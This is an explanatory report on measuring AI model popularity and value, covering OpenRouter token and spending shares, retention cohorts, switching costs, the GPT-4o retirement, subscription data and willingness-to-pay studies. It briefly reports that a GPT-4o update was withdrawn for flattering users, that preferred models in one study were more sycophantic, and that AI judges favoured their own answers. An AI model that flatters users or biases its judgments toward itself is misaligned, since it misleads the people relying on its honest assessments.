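A model's popularity depends heavily on the unit of measurement. Borri and colleagues give these shares for the week of 13 April 2026:

| | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 45.2% | 54.8% |
| Tokens | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| Dollars spent | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Open-weight models accounted for almost half of token use but less than a sixth of spending, because customers paid about five times as much per token for closed models. Between January 2024 and April 2026, token use became more evenly spread among developers, from the equivalent of about seven equal-sized companies to nine, while spending became more concentrated, from the equivalent of five to three.

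Spending is usually better evidence that customers value a model, because they gave up money to use it. But spending also rises with price. If a developer doubles its price and use falls by a third, its revenue rises by a third even though the model is the same. List prices are also an unreliable guide to spending. Demirer and colleagues found that the average list price, weighted by use, was roughly constant in 2025, but Borri and colleagues, who could see what customers actually paid, found that the price paid fell by about 30% over the same period.

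Counting users stops a few large apps from dominating the result, but it gives someone who tried a model once the same weight as a company that depends on it. Up to January 2026, OpenRouter accounts made 11.5 million first uses of open-weight models and 6.9 million of closed ones. Many of these must have been out of curiosity, since only about one in twenty led to use in the twelfth week.

The measures also differ in how much they cost to fake. OpenRouter's public ranking uses tokens, which can be very cheap. In October 2026, Kimi K3 ranked tenth among the 26 models in The Stochastic Parrot's sample, with 8.5 trillion tokens. At $0.15 per million, about the price of Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025, that many tokens would cost $1.3 million. But a developer that secretly bought them from itself would lose only about $70,000 in OpenRouter's fees, plus computing costs. Spending would be harder to fake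 on the same scale because the fee rises with the amount spent. None of these studies checks for such purchases.

### Free launches

A developer can increase its model's usage without faking any of it by giving the model away. When xAI released its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 in late August 2025, it made deals with coding apps and subsidised the price. The model was free in Roo Code, a popular coding app. Within a week it had a large share of OpenRouter's tokens and had replaced Anthropic's models as the most used for programming.

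Those tokens came mostly from new use. Demirer and colleagues found no change in the growth of other leading models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, which was perhaps the best coding model at the time. Programmers evidently used the free model for plenty of extra work while continuing to pay for Claude. Grok would appear to have beaten Claude in a ranking by tokens, although few customers seem to have chosen one over the other.

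Spending was distributed differently from token use. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Anthropic received more than 60% of the money spent on programming for most of the period they studied, although they left xAI out of that comparison because of its giveaway. But some of the demand for Grok did not depend on the giveaway. Even after they excluded the free launch period, Grok processed more tokens than any other reasoning model in late 2025, though at a low price.

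OpenRouter's data also include models that developers test under invented names before launch, as they do on Arena. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, first appeared as a free model called Optimus Alpha. Demirer and colleagues count these models separately and exclude free requests from some of their analyses, but warn that errors may remain.

### Long agent runs

Agents use far more tokens than people who ask single questions. Borri and colleagues classify a request as agentic if the model calls an outside tool, such as a search engine. Such requests accounted for a very small share of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2024 and 52.2% by April 2026.

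Most of these tokens are input, the text that the model reads. By late 2025, the average request on OpenRouter contained about 6,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, and programming requests often had more than 20,000 input tokens. An agent typically sends the whole history of its work back to the model at every step, so the same text is counted repeatedly.

Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of code, adds 1,000 tokens to the history at each step, and rereads everything each time. It reads 590,000 tokens in total if it finishes in 20 steps, while a weaker model that needs 40 steps for the same job reads 1.58 million. The weaker model would look more popular because it used 2.7 times as many tokens. Reasoning models also use more tokens, because the text they write while working out an answer counts as output.

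Spending corrects for some of this because hosts can store text that a model has already read and charge much less when it comes up again. By April 2026, stored text made up roughly two-fifths to half of all tokens, which is one reason agents' share of spending has grown more slowly than their share of tokens. But at the same price per token, customers would still spend more per job on the weaker model than on the stronger one. The ideal unit would be a finished job that satisfied the customer, but OpenRouter doesn't record that.

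### Automatic routing

Software now makes many of the choices that appear in the data. Developers can set OpenRouter to switch to a second model when the first is unavailable, and an app may send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Borri and colleagues attribute part of the fall in the price of agents' tokens to requests going to cheaper models, as companies struggle with growing bills.

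A person still chose the routing rule, and a company that tests several models carefully before writing one may choose better than someone picking from a menu. But that single decision appears in the token count as millions of choices. Developers also gain share when their models are cheap and available at the right moment. If an expensive model fails for an hour and every request goes to the fallback, the fallback's share rises even though nobody preferred it.

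### The rise of open-weight models

The share of OpenRouter's tokens going to open-weight models has risen, though not steadily.

| Date | Open-weight share of tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 25% | Demirer and colleagues |
| August 2025 | 45% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Late 2025 | 25% to 33% | Demirer and colleagues; Aubakirova and colleagues |
| April 2026 | 48.4% | Borri and colleagues |
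| Around mid-2026 | 69.1% | Tunguz |

The most recent figure comes from an undated post by the investor Tunguz. It covers only models listed individually in the data, so it may overstate the rise since April. Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall in late 2025 to the popularity of xAI's closed models, particularly Grok Code Fast 1, so it had little to do with the open-weight models themselves.

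Open-weight models were already about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar scores in 2025, so their low price alone can't explain why their share rose afterwards. Capability probably played a large part. When one model is already much cheaper, a small gain in capability can bring it more work than another large price cut. In the earlier example, model B ($10 a task, 90% success) is a better buy than model A ($2, 80%) only for tasks worth more than $80. If A's success rate rises to 85% and neither price changes, that threshold doubles to $160, and A becomes the better buy for tasks worth between $80 and $160. If A's price halves instead, the threshold rises only to $90.

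Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight use jumped when developers released strong new models, such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and stayed higher after the first few weeks. The lasting increase suggests that these models gave users better results, because the attention that new models attract would probably have faded on its own.

Agents may also have increased the cheaper model's share, even if price per token and capability stayed the same. If a task takes ten times as many tokens, using the cheaper model saves ten times as much. Customers who could ignore the price difference on a short question may notice it on an agent's monthly bill.

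Some customers chose open-weight models for their looser rules. In 2025, roleplay made up about half of open-weight use on OpenRouter, and Aubakirova and colleagues think lighter content filters were part of the appeal. A closed model that refused to write the same scenes would lose those customers, however capable it was. But by April 2026, programming had also become a major use of open-weight models, and customers can check whether code works.

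The spending figures suggest that open-weight models had not fully caught up by then. Customers could easily have switched to them and paid about a fifth as much per token, yet 84.7% of spending still went to closed models. Unless brand or habit explains most of that spending, many customers believed that closed models were better for their most valuable work.

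## Who stays with a model, and why

A customer can try a new model on OpenRouter for a few cents, so first use may show little more than curiosity. Continued use is better evidence of capability, because the customer has had months to see the results. But people also stay with a model because switching is too much trouble.

### Reading a retention curve

Analysts usually measure retention by cohort, a group of users who started in the same period. If 1,000 accounts first use a model in May and 400 of them use it in October, the May cohort's retention at month five is 40%. Plotting that share month by month gives the cohort's retention curve.

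The slope of a retention curve matters as well as its height. One cohort might lose half its users in the first month and then decline slowly to 40% by month five. Another might reach the same 40% by month five by losing a sixth of its remaining users every month. If those rates continue, the first cohort will have 27% of its users after a year and the second only 11%. The first lost most of its casual users early, and most of the rest have kept using the model.

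### The cohorts that stayed

Aubakirova and colleagues drew these curves for widely used models on OpenRouter. Most cohorts shrank quickly, with a few exceptions:

| Model | What happened to its cohorts |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | The May 2025 cohort kept about 40% of its users at month five, and later cohorts kept far fewer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The June 2025 cohort also kept about 40%, and later cohorts kept far fewer |
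| GPT-4o mini | The July 2024 launch cohort lasted, and all later ones left quickly |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick | Every cohort left quickly |
| DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 | No cohort was stable, but some grew again after shrinking |

Aubakirova and colleagues explain the lasting cohorts by the "Glass Slipper" effect. At any time, customers have some jobs that no model can do well enough or cheaply enough, and they try each new model on them. When one works, they build it into their software and stay, even after other models catch up. People who arrive later tend to have jobs that several models can do, so they switch between models. On this view, a lasting early cohort is a sign that a kind of work has just become possible, and a model without one probably did nothing that its rivals couldn't. Some DeepSeek users returned after two or three months, and the researchers suggest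 that they had tried the alternatives and found them worse.

All five authors have a commercial interest in this market, three through OpenRouter and two through a16z. They recommend that developers and investors treat lasting user cohorts as perhaps the best early sign of a model's commercial success.

The study doesn't test this explanation, though it is plausible. Aubakirova and colleagues couldn't read the prompts, so they couldn't check whether the customers who stayed were doing anything new. They infer that a model fitted a customer's work because the customer stayed, then use that fit to explain why the customer stayed.

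The most extreme case, GPT-4o mini, also suggests that price may have mattered more than capability. It was a small, cheap model, and OpenAI already sold a stronger one when it launched. If GPT-4o mini made new work possible, it probably did so by making that work affordable. But a low price wasn't enough by itself, since Gemini 2.0 Flash was also cheap and among the most used models on the site, yet none of its cohorts lasted.

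### Switching costs

A switching cost is the money, time and risk involved in moving from one model to another. A company may have to rewrite its prompts, repeat its tests and retrain its staff. An individual may lose a chat history and an assistant adapted to their tastes. One person interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) kept using Gemini for a hobby because it already had information about their love of birds, and giving it to another model would have taken too much effort.

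Suppose every month each customer gets an offer from a rival that would save them between $0 and $1,000, with every amount equally likely. The customer leaves if the saving is greater than the cost of switching. Models A and B are equally capable, but A is harder to leave. Model C is as easy to leave as B but more capable, and giving up that advantage would cost the customer $150.

| Model | Value of extra capability | Cost of leaving | Share who stay each month | Share left after five months |
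|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $950 | 95% | 77% |
| B | $0 | $800 | 80% | 33% |
| C | $150 | $800 | 95% | 77% |

Customers stay with a model when the value of its extra capability plus the cost of leaving exceeds the rival's offer. A retention curve shows only the sum of the two, so it can't show how much is due to capability. Model A keeps more than twice as many customers as model B without being any more capable, and its curve is identical to that of model C, which is more capable than B.

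Switching models takes effort even on OpenRouter, but customers will still move if they save enough money. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a report that Lindy, a startup, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

### Early users and later ones

People who try a model in its first days may differ from those who come later. Suppose that 60% of professional users stay with a model for five months, compared with 5% of casual users. A launch cohort that is 60% professionals keeps 38% of its users, while a later cohort that is 20% professionals keeps 16%, even though the model suits each type of user equally well in both cohorts.

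This could account for much of the pattern on OpenRouter. Anthropic released Claude 4 Sonnet on 22 May 2025, so the May cohort contains only people who used it in its first ten days. Many were probably already using Claude 3.7 Sonnet every day. Google had offered preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro since March, so some of the model's "new" users in June may have been using it for months.

People's first AI tool may also shape what they think of it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people, recruited mainly from online technology forums. ChatGPT users who had started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher out of five than those who had come from a competitor. Habit could explain the gap, but so could the fact that people who dislike their first tool tend to leave it.

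### Successors and the meaning of "active"

Later cohorts also have less time before a better model arrives. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, at the same price as Claude 4 Sonnet. The May cohort had four months before that release, while the August cohort had about one. Comparing the two cohorts the same number of months after they started therefore makes the August cohort look less loyal.

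The May cohort's 40% at month five comes from October, when the newer Claude was already available, which suggests a strong attachment to the old model. But if the newer model was better and cost the same, customers probably didn't stay because the old one was more capable. They may have had working software that they didn't want to test again, or they may have been using both models.

The study counts a user as retained in any month they return, even after a gap. A user still counts if they have moved nearly all their work to a rival and send the old model only an occasional request, or if their software uses it only as a fallback when another model fails. The returning DeepSeek users may have compared it with its rivals, as the study suggests, but they may also have had seasonal work or found their usual model unavailable.

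### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could distinguish these explanations better by following accounts across models. If customers who leave Claude 4 Sonnet go mainly to its successor, Anthropic has kept them, and the old model's curve overstates the loss. Li and colleagues, who found continuing demand for old Qwen models, say that proving inertia would take such records or a survival analysis, which estimates the chance of leaving in each month. Measuring the share of an account's work that a model handles would also separate customers who rely on the model from those who keep it as a backup.

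A change in how hard it is to leave would reveal even more. *Selling Subscriptions* (2025) studied such a change, the replacement of payment cards. Subscriptions normally renew unless the subscriber cancels, but after a card is replaced, the subscriber has to update the payment details to keep the service. Retention fell sharply in the months when cards changed, which means that many subscribers had been paying for services they wouldn't have chosen again. The study estimates that this inertia roughly doubles sellers' revenue on average. None of its data concern AI, but the same test could work for chatbot subscriptions.

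To find out whether customers stay because of a model's capability, researchers would also need to test the models on the customers' own work. If a lasting cohort had jobs that only its model could do at launch, that would support the Glass Slipper explanation. Switching costs or habit would be more likely if other models could already do those jobs.

### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and simultaneously removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) described the removal as the biggest complaint about the launch on one large forum. OpenAI had called GPT-5 its most advanced model, but within days it restored GPT-4o for subscribers on its $20 plan. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) linked the reversal to people cancelling. OpenAI then made GPT-4o available to all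 paying users by default, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 #keep4o posts from the nine days around the launch of GPT-5. Of the 611 posts that fitted at least one of the study's categories, about two-thirds expressed an emotional bond with GPT-4o, nearly a third described depending on it for work, and some did both. Many users also objected to losing the choice, including one who wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

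That user granted that GPT-5 might be more capable but still didn't want it. Others did complain about capability, saying that GPT-5 was less creative and less reliable for complex work. They may have been right about their own tasks, since a model can improve on average while getting worse at some tasks. However, the 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag.

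Users also called the newer models cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such claims and concluded that the models' empathy had not changed. It describes the protest as grief over a lost companion rather than a considered judgment about capability. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model flattered users, so some of the warmth that people missed may have been a fault.

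OpenAI (2026) later said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI said it had since made its newer models warmer and let users adjust their tone. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

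That figure understates how common the attachment was. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users, so most of the users it counts couldn't choose the model. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Even so, nearly everyone who could have kept GPT-4o had stopped using it daily within six months, which suggests that most people's attachment was weak or that the newer models had become good substitutes.

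Users protested again around the retirement. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which covers the first removal and the retirement, classified about 57,000 posts. Posts about users' experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI made up 30% of the total. Some business customers kept access to GPT-4o in custom chatbots until 3 April, when OpenAI withdrew it completely. OpenAI had given most users 15 days' notice of the retirement. In May, it announced the retirement of two other old models, with 30 days' notice for one and 90 for the other, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes* (2026).

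When a developer retires a model, retention falls to zero whatever users think of it. A retention study has to stop counting those users at that point instead of treating them as people who chose to leave.

### Who cancels a subscription

The best evidence on consumers comes from card payments. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) tracked payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in American card records up to April 2026. They found that each company kept between 20% and 45% of its paying customers for a year. 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, gives one-year retention rates of about 45% for OpenAI, 33% for xAI, 30% for Anthropic and 25% for Google, compared with nearly 70% for Netflix and Spotify.

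OpenAI lost 23% of new subscribers in the first month. Over the next eleven months, the share remaining fell from 77% to 45%, an average loss of about 5% of the remaining subscribers each month. Many of the early leavers had probably paid for a month to try the service.

Egan and colleagues also found that in the month when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of people who switched to that company or resubscribed rose by about 25%, and the increase was almost as large the month after. This is better evidence that customers follow capability than a high retention rate would be, because it ties their choices to a change in the model. But a launch also brings publicity and new features, which could explain some of the rise. A 25% rise would also take the number of people switching from, say, four in 100 to five, so most customers don't switch when a better model appears.

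The paper interprets low retention and frequent switching as signs that the services are similar and easy to leave. Paying for several at once has also become less common as each service has become more capable. Still, a cancellation doesn't always mean someone has left. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, points out that card records don't show free accounts or subscriptions paid for by an employer. A customer who cancels because the free version of ChatGPT is good enough looks the same in these records as one who has stopped using it. One of the researchers is a paid consultant to Fiserv, the payments company that supplied the data, though he says it did not direct the study.

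PNC Bank's data are more encouraging. The bank found that AI subscriptions were "getting stickier", according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. Both findings could be true, because retention can improve and still be low.

How easily users can leave an assistant may affect whether they stay as much as how well it suits them. In June 2026, Zou asked 1,999 American users why they used their main assistant, for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026). Claude's users gave it the highest score for suiting their needs, 4.0 out of five, and the lowest for habit, yet in the card data Anthropic kept fewer customers than OpenAI. Gemini's users reported the least difficulty in switching, and Google kept the fewest customers. The comparison is rough because most survey respondents didn't pay for their assistant. Zou works for Profound,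 which sells software to marketers.

### Businesses add before they replace

Ramp, a corporate card provider, tracks AI spending by its American business customers. In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a monthly cancellation rate of about 4% among these businesses, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. At that rate, a vendor keeps 61% of its customers for a year, well above the figures for consumers. Anthropic was growing fast, but 79% of its customers also paid OpenAI, so Ramp concluded that businesses were adding Anthropic rather than switching to it.

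Cancellation counts can miss a gradual move. A company that shifts nine-tenths of its work to Claude but keeps a few ChatGPT subscriptions hasn't cancelled anything. By April, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, with 34.4% of businesses paying Anthropic and 32.3% paying OpenAI, and 52% of the businesses that paid either company paid both (Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026)). Those figures imply that about two-thirds of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, down from 79% in January. Ramp also reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. Since two-thirds and 43% add up to more than 100%, some of the businesses counted as switching must still have been paying OpenAI.

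A stronger model doesn't always attract a lot of new business. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* shows Anthropic's share rising by only a third of a percentage point in August 2026, to 43.8%. Ramp's economist called businesses' adoption of Claude Fable 5 mediocre and noted growing interest in cheaper models.

### Leaving over something else

The number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT's mobile app nearly quadrupled from 27 to 28 February 2026, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis by the app-data company Sensor Tower. ChatGPT's capabilities had not changed, but OpenAI had just announced a deal with the US military, and Anthropic had refused one. Claude's American downloads rose 51% on 28 February, and its subscription revenue in the app rose by about a quarter.

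Most users stayed. ChatGPT's daily American audience fell 13% that Saturday, but a few days later it was only 2% smaller than the week before. Claude had also recently added a way to import what another assistant remembered about a user, which made leaving easier. Someone looking only at retention curves could have thought that users left because of the models' quality rather than in protest.

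## What people pay for, including brand and status

A person who pays $20 for a month of ChatGPT expects the paid plan to be worth at least $20 more to them than the free one. This is a guess, because they pay before they use the plan. One subscriber might have refused to pay $21 and another might have paid $500, but their card records would look the same. To find out the most people would pay, researchers have to ask them, or change the price and see who leaves.

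### How researchers elicit a price

People who are simply asked what they would pay have little reason to think hard about it. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published a method in 1964 that rewards an honest answer. A person bids for a product, and a random draw sets the price. If the price is no higher than the bid, the person buys at that price. Otherwise, they keep their money. Suppose a model is worth $7 to someone. If they bid $10 and the draw is $9, they overpay by $2. If they bid $5 and the draw is $6, they miss a gain of $1. Bidding $7 avoids both mistakes.

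Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, used this method with 117 Americans. They rated answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without knowing which was which, chose one model, and bid up to $15 for access to it. The average bid was $6.70, and about one person in eight bid nothing. Ratings of the chosen model's style and clarity explained less than 1% of the variation in bids.

This result doesn't show that people won't pay for better answers. Karim never carried out the purchases, so participants had less reason to bid carefully. Most also gave their chosen model high ratings, so the ratings varied little and could explain little of the difference in bids. Each person bid only on their favourite, so the bids can't be used to rank the models. The people who chose Grok bid $8.10 on average and those who chose ChatGPT bid $5.50, but these were different people with different incomes,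 and only 20 chose ChatGPT.

Asking the same person about every model is a better design, because differences in income then largely cancel out. In *PRISM-X*, by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four unnamed models and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. But the payments were again hypothetical, and the models participants preferred were also wordier and more sycophantic than the standard one, so a higher price need not mean a more capable model.

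### What AI access is worth

In the best-known estimate, published in the Wall Street Journal in 2025, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson found that AI tools are worth about $98 a month to the average American user. They multiplied this by 82 million users and 12 months to get about $97 billion a year, as quoted in the economics blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025). Four leading AI companies took in only about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States in 2024, according to another extract in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

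Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, explain how they obtained the figure. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a certain sum, which they picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. Each person saw only one offer. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers:

P(a user accepts $p) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × ln p))

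The median value is the amount that half of users would accept. The mean is the total of the shares of users who would refuse each successive dollar, up to $500. Someone who requires $30 refuses 30 of these dollars, so the total equals the average amount that users require.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
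| American adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total value per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

In March 2026, half of users would have given up every AI tool for a month for about $11. The mean was 11 times as high, or about $120, because a minority wanted hundreds of dollars. The mean also depends heavily on the highest amount the researchers counted. About 12% of people refused even $500, and a limit of $1,000 would have raised the mean to about $200, based on the curve implied by the published mean and median.

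These figures measure how much money people would accept to give up AI tools they already have, and people usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. But a subscriber who gives up AI also saves the subscription fee, so the figures leave out the value that the fee covers. Nobody in the survey gave up their tools or received money.

The date of the $98 figure is uncertain. The newspaper article applied it to 2024, and Collis's slides, published by Ivey Business School, date the survey to the end of 2024. But the 2026 paper attributes it to a survey of 1,491 people in July 2025, and reports a median of $0.52 from a smaller survey in December 2024. The paper gives the fullest account, so $98 probably describes mid-2025. In that case, Caoui's estimate of users' gains between 2024 and 2025 probably starts from too high a value, because it uses $98 for 2024.

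The newest estimate, from July 2026, puts the total value at $183 billion a year, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. All the growth since March came from new users, and the value per user fell slightly. Models hadn't got worse, but newer users may have less use for AI than early adopters, or the small fall may be chance.

### Why this value does not rank models

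The survey asked about giving up all AI tools at once. Suppose a user would have to be paid $100 to give up AI for a month but only $5 to give up ChatGPT, because Gemini would do nearly as well. For that user, the $100 measures how useful AI is, and the $5 measures how much better ChatGPT is than the next best option. If every company's model improved equally, the $100 could double while the $5 stayed the same.

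Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in the value reported by users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Even a large difference wouldn't have shown how the models rank, because people choose different tools for different work. If programmers value AI highly and tend to use Claude, Claude's users will report high values whether or not Claude is the best model.

Awan and colleagues asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25%, which is $5 on a $20 plan. Thirty would keep their plan, 15 would move to a cheaper one, 14 would switch to a competitor and 10 would stop using AI altogether. If the 14 predicted their behavior correctly, they would not pay an extra $5 a month to keep ChatGPT over its closest rival and avoid the trouble of switching. But it is hard to believe that one subscriber in seven would give up AI over $5 when free versions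 exist, so the other answers may be unreliable too. Claude subscribers answered similarly, but there were only 18 of them.

### Paying more for lower scores

Some customers pay more for a model that scores worse. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compared the prices, use and scores of models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Closed models cost about six times as much as open-weight ones but accounted for about 80% of tokens and 96% of revenue. The open-weight models that people used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

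Open-weight models were also catching up faster. In early 2024, they took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model's GPQA score, compared with 13 weeks in early 2025.

Nagle and Yue then compared models with similar prices and scores, and found that open-weight models got 63% to 88% less use. These comparisons can't show that being open-weight caused the difference, because the models also differed in reputation and reliability. But in some cases the closed model looked worse on every published measure:

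| | GPT-4.1 (closed) | Qwen 235B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on GPQA | 67% | 75% |
| Score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test | 46% | 52% |
| Price per million input tokens | $2.00 | $0.18 |

GPT-4.1 was nevertheless used far more. To estimate what such choices cost, Nagle and Yue identified closed models for which a cheaper open-weight model had a higher benchmark score, and calculated what would have happened if all users of those closed models had switched. The average price would have fallen by about 70% and the average score would have risen by 14%. OpenRouter's customers would have saved about $32 million over 14 weeks. Applying the same percentage saving to the world market for API access, estimated at $35.1 billion, gives savings of $24.8 billion in 2025.

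The researchers say this shows that price and benchmark scores don't explain customers' choices, but doesn't prove that customers are irrational. Nagle told Eastwood in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that most organisations don't need to pay six times as much for a small improvement in performance, and should stop "defaulting to what's popular."

### What the extra money may buy

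Customers may have been paying for capability that the benchmarks didn't measure. Much of the spending that Nagle and Yue would move to other models was on Claude Sonnet 4 and its predecessor, which many people used as coding agents. LiveCodeBench consists of short competition problems, and a model can do well on those without being able to work through a large program for an hour. The simulation also used one benchmark at a time, so when it used GPQA, an open-weight model with a better science score could replace Claude on a programming job.

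The estimated savings also depend on the new model using no more tokens than the old one. If the new model costs a fifth as much per token but needs three times as many tokens, the saving falls from 80% to 40%. If it also fails more often and someone has to fix its work, there may be no saving.

Some buyers want things that have nothing to do with capability, such as a reliable service, a contract with a company they can sue, or control over their data. Zou asked American users to choose between imaginary plans that differed in price and features, including whether the company's staff could read users' conversations. By comparing how strongly people reacted to each feature and to each extra dollar, Zou estimated that keeping human reviewers out was worth $11.20 a month to them, more than half the price of a typical subscription.

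A company can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so privacy isn't always a reason to choose a closed model. Nagle and Yue found that some organisations wrongly believed that using an open-weight model would expose their data to competitors. Others confused a model trained in China with a service that sends data there.

Habit and the cost of testing also matter. Suppose a task uses 10,000 tokens, nearly all of them input. At the prices in the table, Qwen saves 1.8 cents per task. If testing and switching to it takes an engineer a day, at a cost of $500, the company recovers the money only after about 27,000 tasks. If each success is worth $10, GPT-4.1 is worth its higher price if it succeeds 0.2 percentage points more often. A small customer can reasonably stay with the more expensive model without testing the other. But an account that uses a billion tokens a month would save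 about $1,800 a month, and such heavy users account for most tokens. Habit is a weaker reason for them to stay, so those who did probably had other reasons or were wasting money.

Nagle and Yue note that some customers could also have saved money by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model. This suggests that they were slow to change models of any kind, so part of the waste may have little to do with open-weight models.

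Many customers eventually switched to open-weight models, which accounted for nearly half of OpenRouter's tokens by April 2026. But in 2025, closed models earned 23 times as much revenue as open-weight models while scoring only about 10% higher, so revenue is a very poor measure of how much two models differ in capability.

### What a name adds

A well-known name can also attract customers. Nagle and Yue adapt an old saying about office computers, "No one ever got fired for buying IBM", to OpenAI. An employee who picks a famous model has an excuse if it fails, even if a lesser-known model was less likely to fail.

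Many people trust famous assistants they have never used. Zou found that 54% of people who knew of ChatGPT but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants. Among non-users, the figure was 60% for Gemini but only 41% for Claude, though 76% of Claude's users ranked it in their top three. Experience may have raised people's trust in Claude, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to use it. Either way, a model with a less familiar name probably loses some customers before they try it.

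To isolate the effect of a brand name, researchers would show people identical answers under randomly assigned names and measure how much more they would pay for one name than another. None of the experiments here does this. Karim reports a "brand premium" for ChatGPT because ratings of its style predicted bids among the people who chose it. But those people never saw the name, so the brand can't explain the result.

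The closest experiment on people is *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), which offered 365 British participants two versions of a made-up assistant, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. Both were really GPT-4o mini. When people saw only the stars, 95% chose the five-star version. When they were also told that the three-star version used less energy, 39% chose it, and their median satisfaction score was 5.3, compared with 6.0 among those who chose the five-star version. The paper calls this difference a placebo effect, which it may well be, but participants chose their own version, so people who care about energy may simply be harder to please.

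Two studies have tested how AI judges respond to real model names. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude changed their scores for the same texts when the names on them changed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that eight AI judges favoured their own answers to medical questions, and that showing them the names reduced this bias by only about 8%. The results differ on how much names matter, and neither study shows how people would react.

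### Three kinds of social demand

People may also choose a model for how it makes them look. In 1899 the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that wealthy people buy expensive and even useless things to show that they can afford them, which he called conspicuous consumption. In 1950 Harvey Leibenstein separated three ways other people can affect what someone buys. In a bandwagon effect, people want a product more because others have it. In a snob effect, they want it less for the same reason. In a Veblen effect, they want it more because others can see that it is expensive.

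| Effect | What it predicts for AI use | What else could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | People use a model more after learning that it is popular | They take popularity as a sign of quality, or want to share prompts with colleagues |
| Snob | Some people leave a model once everyone has it | The service gets slower as it gets busier |
| Veblen | A higher public price raises use where others can see it, and a secret discount does no harm | People take a high price as a sign of capability |

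A bandwagon effect makes a popular model look better than it is. Suppose a new model attracts 100 customers because it is more capable, and every ten customers attract three more who follow them. The 100 bring in 30, who bring in nine, and so on, until the model has about 143. With a snob effect of the same size, where every ten customers put off three others, the model would be just as capable but end up with about 77.

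Bandwagon effects seem likely in AI because rankings show which models are popular, but none of these studies separates bandwagon effects from the use of popularity as a clue to quality. There is almost no evidence of snob or Veblen effects. A Veblen effect is especially unlikely in API purchases, because a company's customers usually can't see which model its software uses or what it costs. Subscriptions are only slightly easier to show off. The best place to look for status effects is in workplaces where colleagues can see how much AI each person uses.

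### Tokenmaxxing

In early 2026, some employers began treating heavy token use as a sign of a good employee. People called the practice of using as many tokens as possible "tokenmaxxing". Companies set up rankings and gave prizes to the heaviest users, and some began offering token budgets as part of employees' pay, according to Built In's *Tokenmaxxing Explained*. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process these tokens, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 of tokens, according to the Associated Press's *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026).

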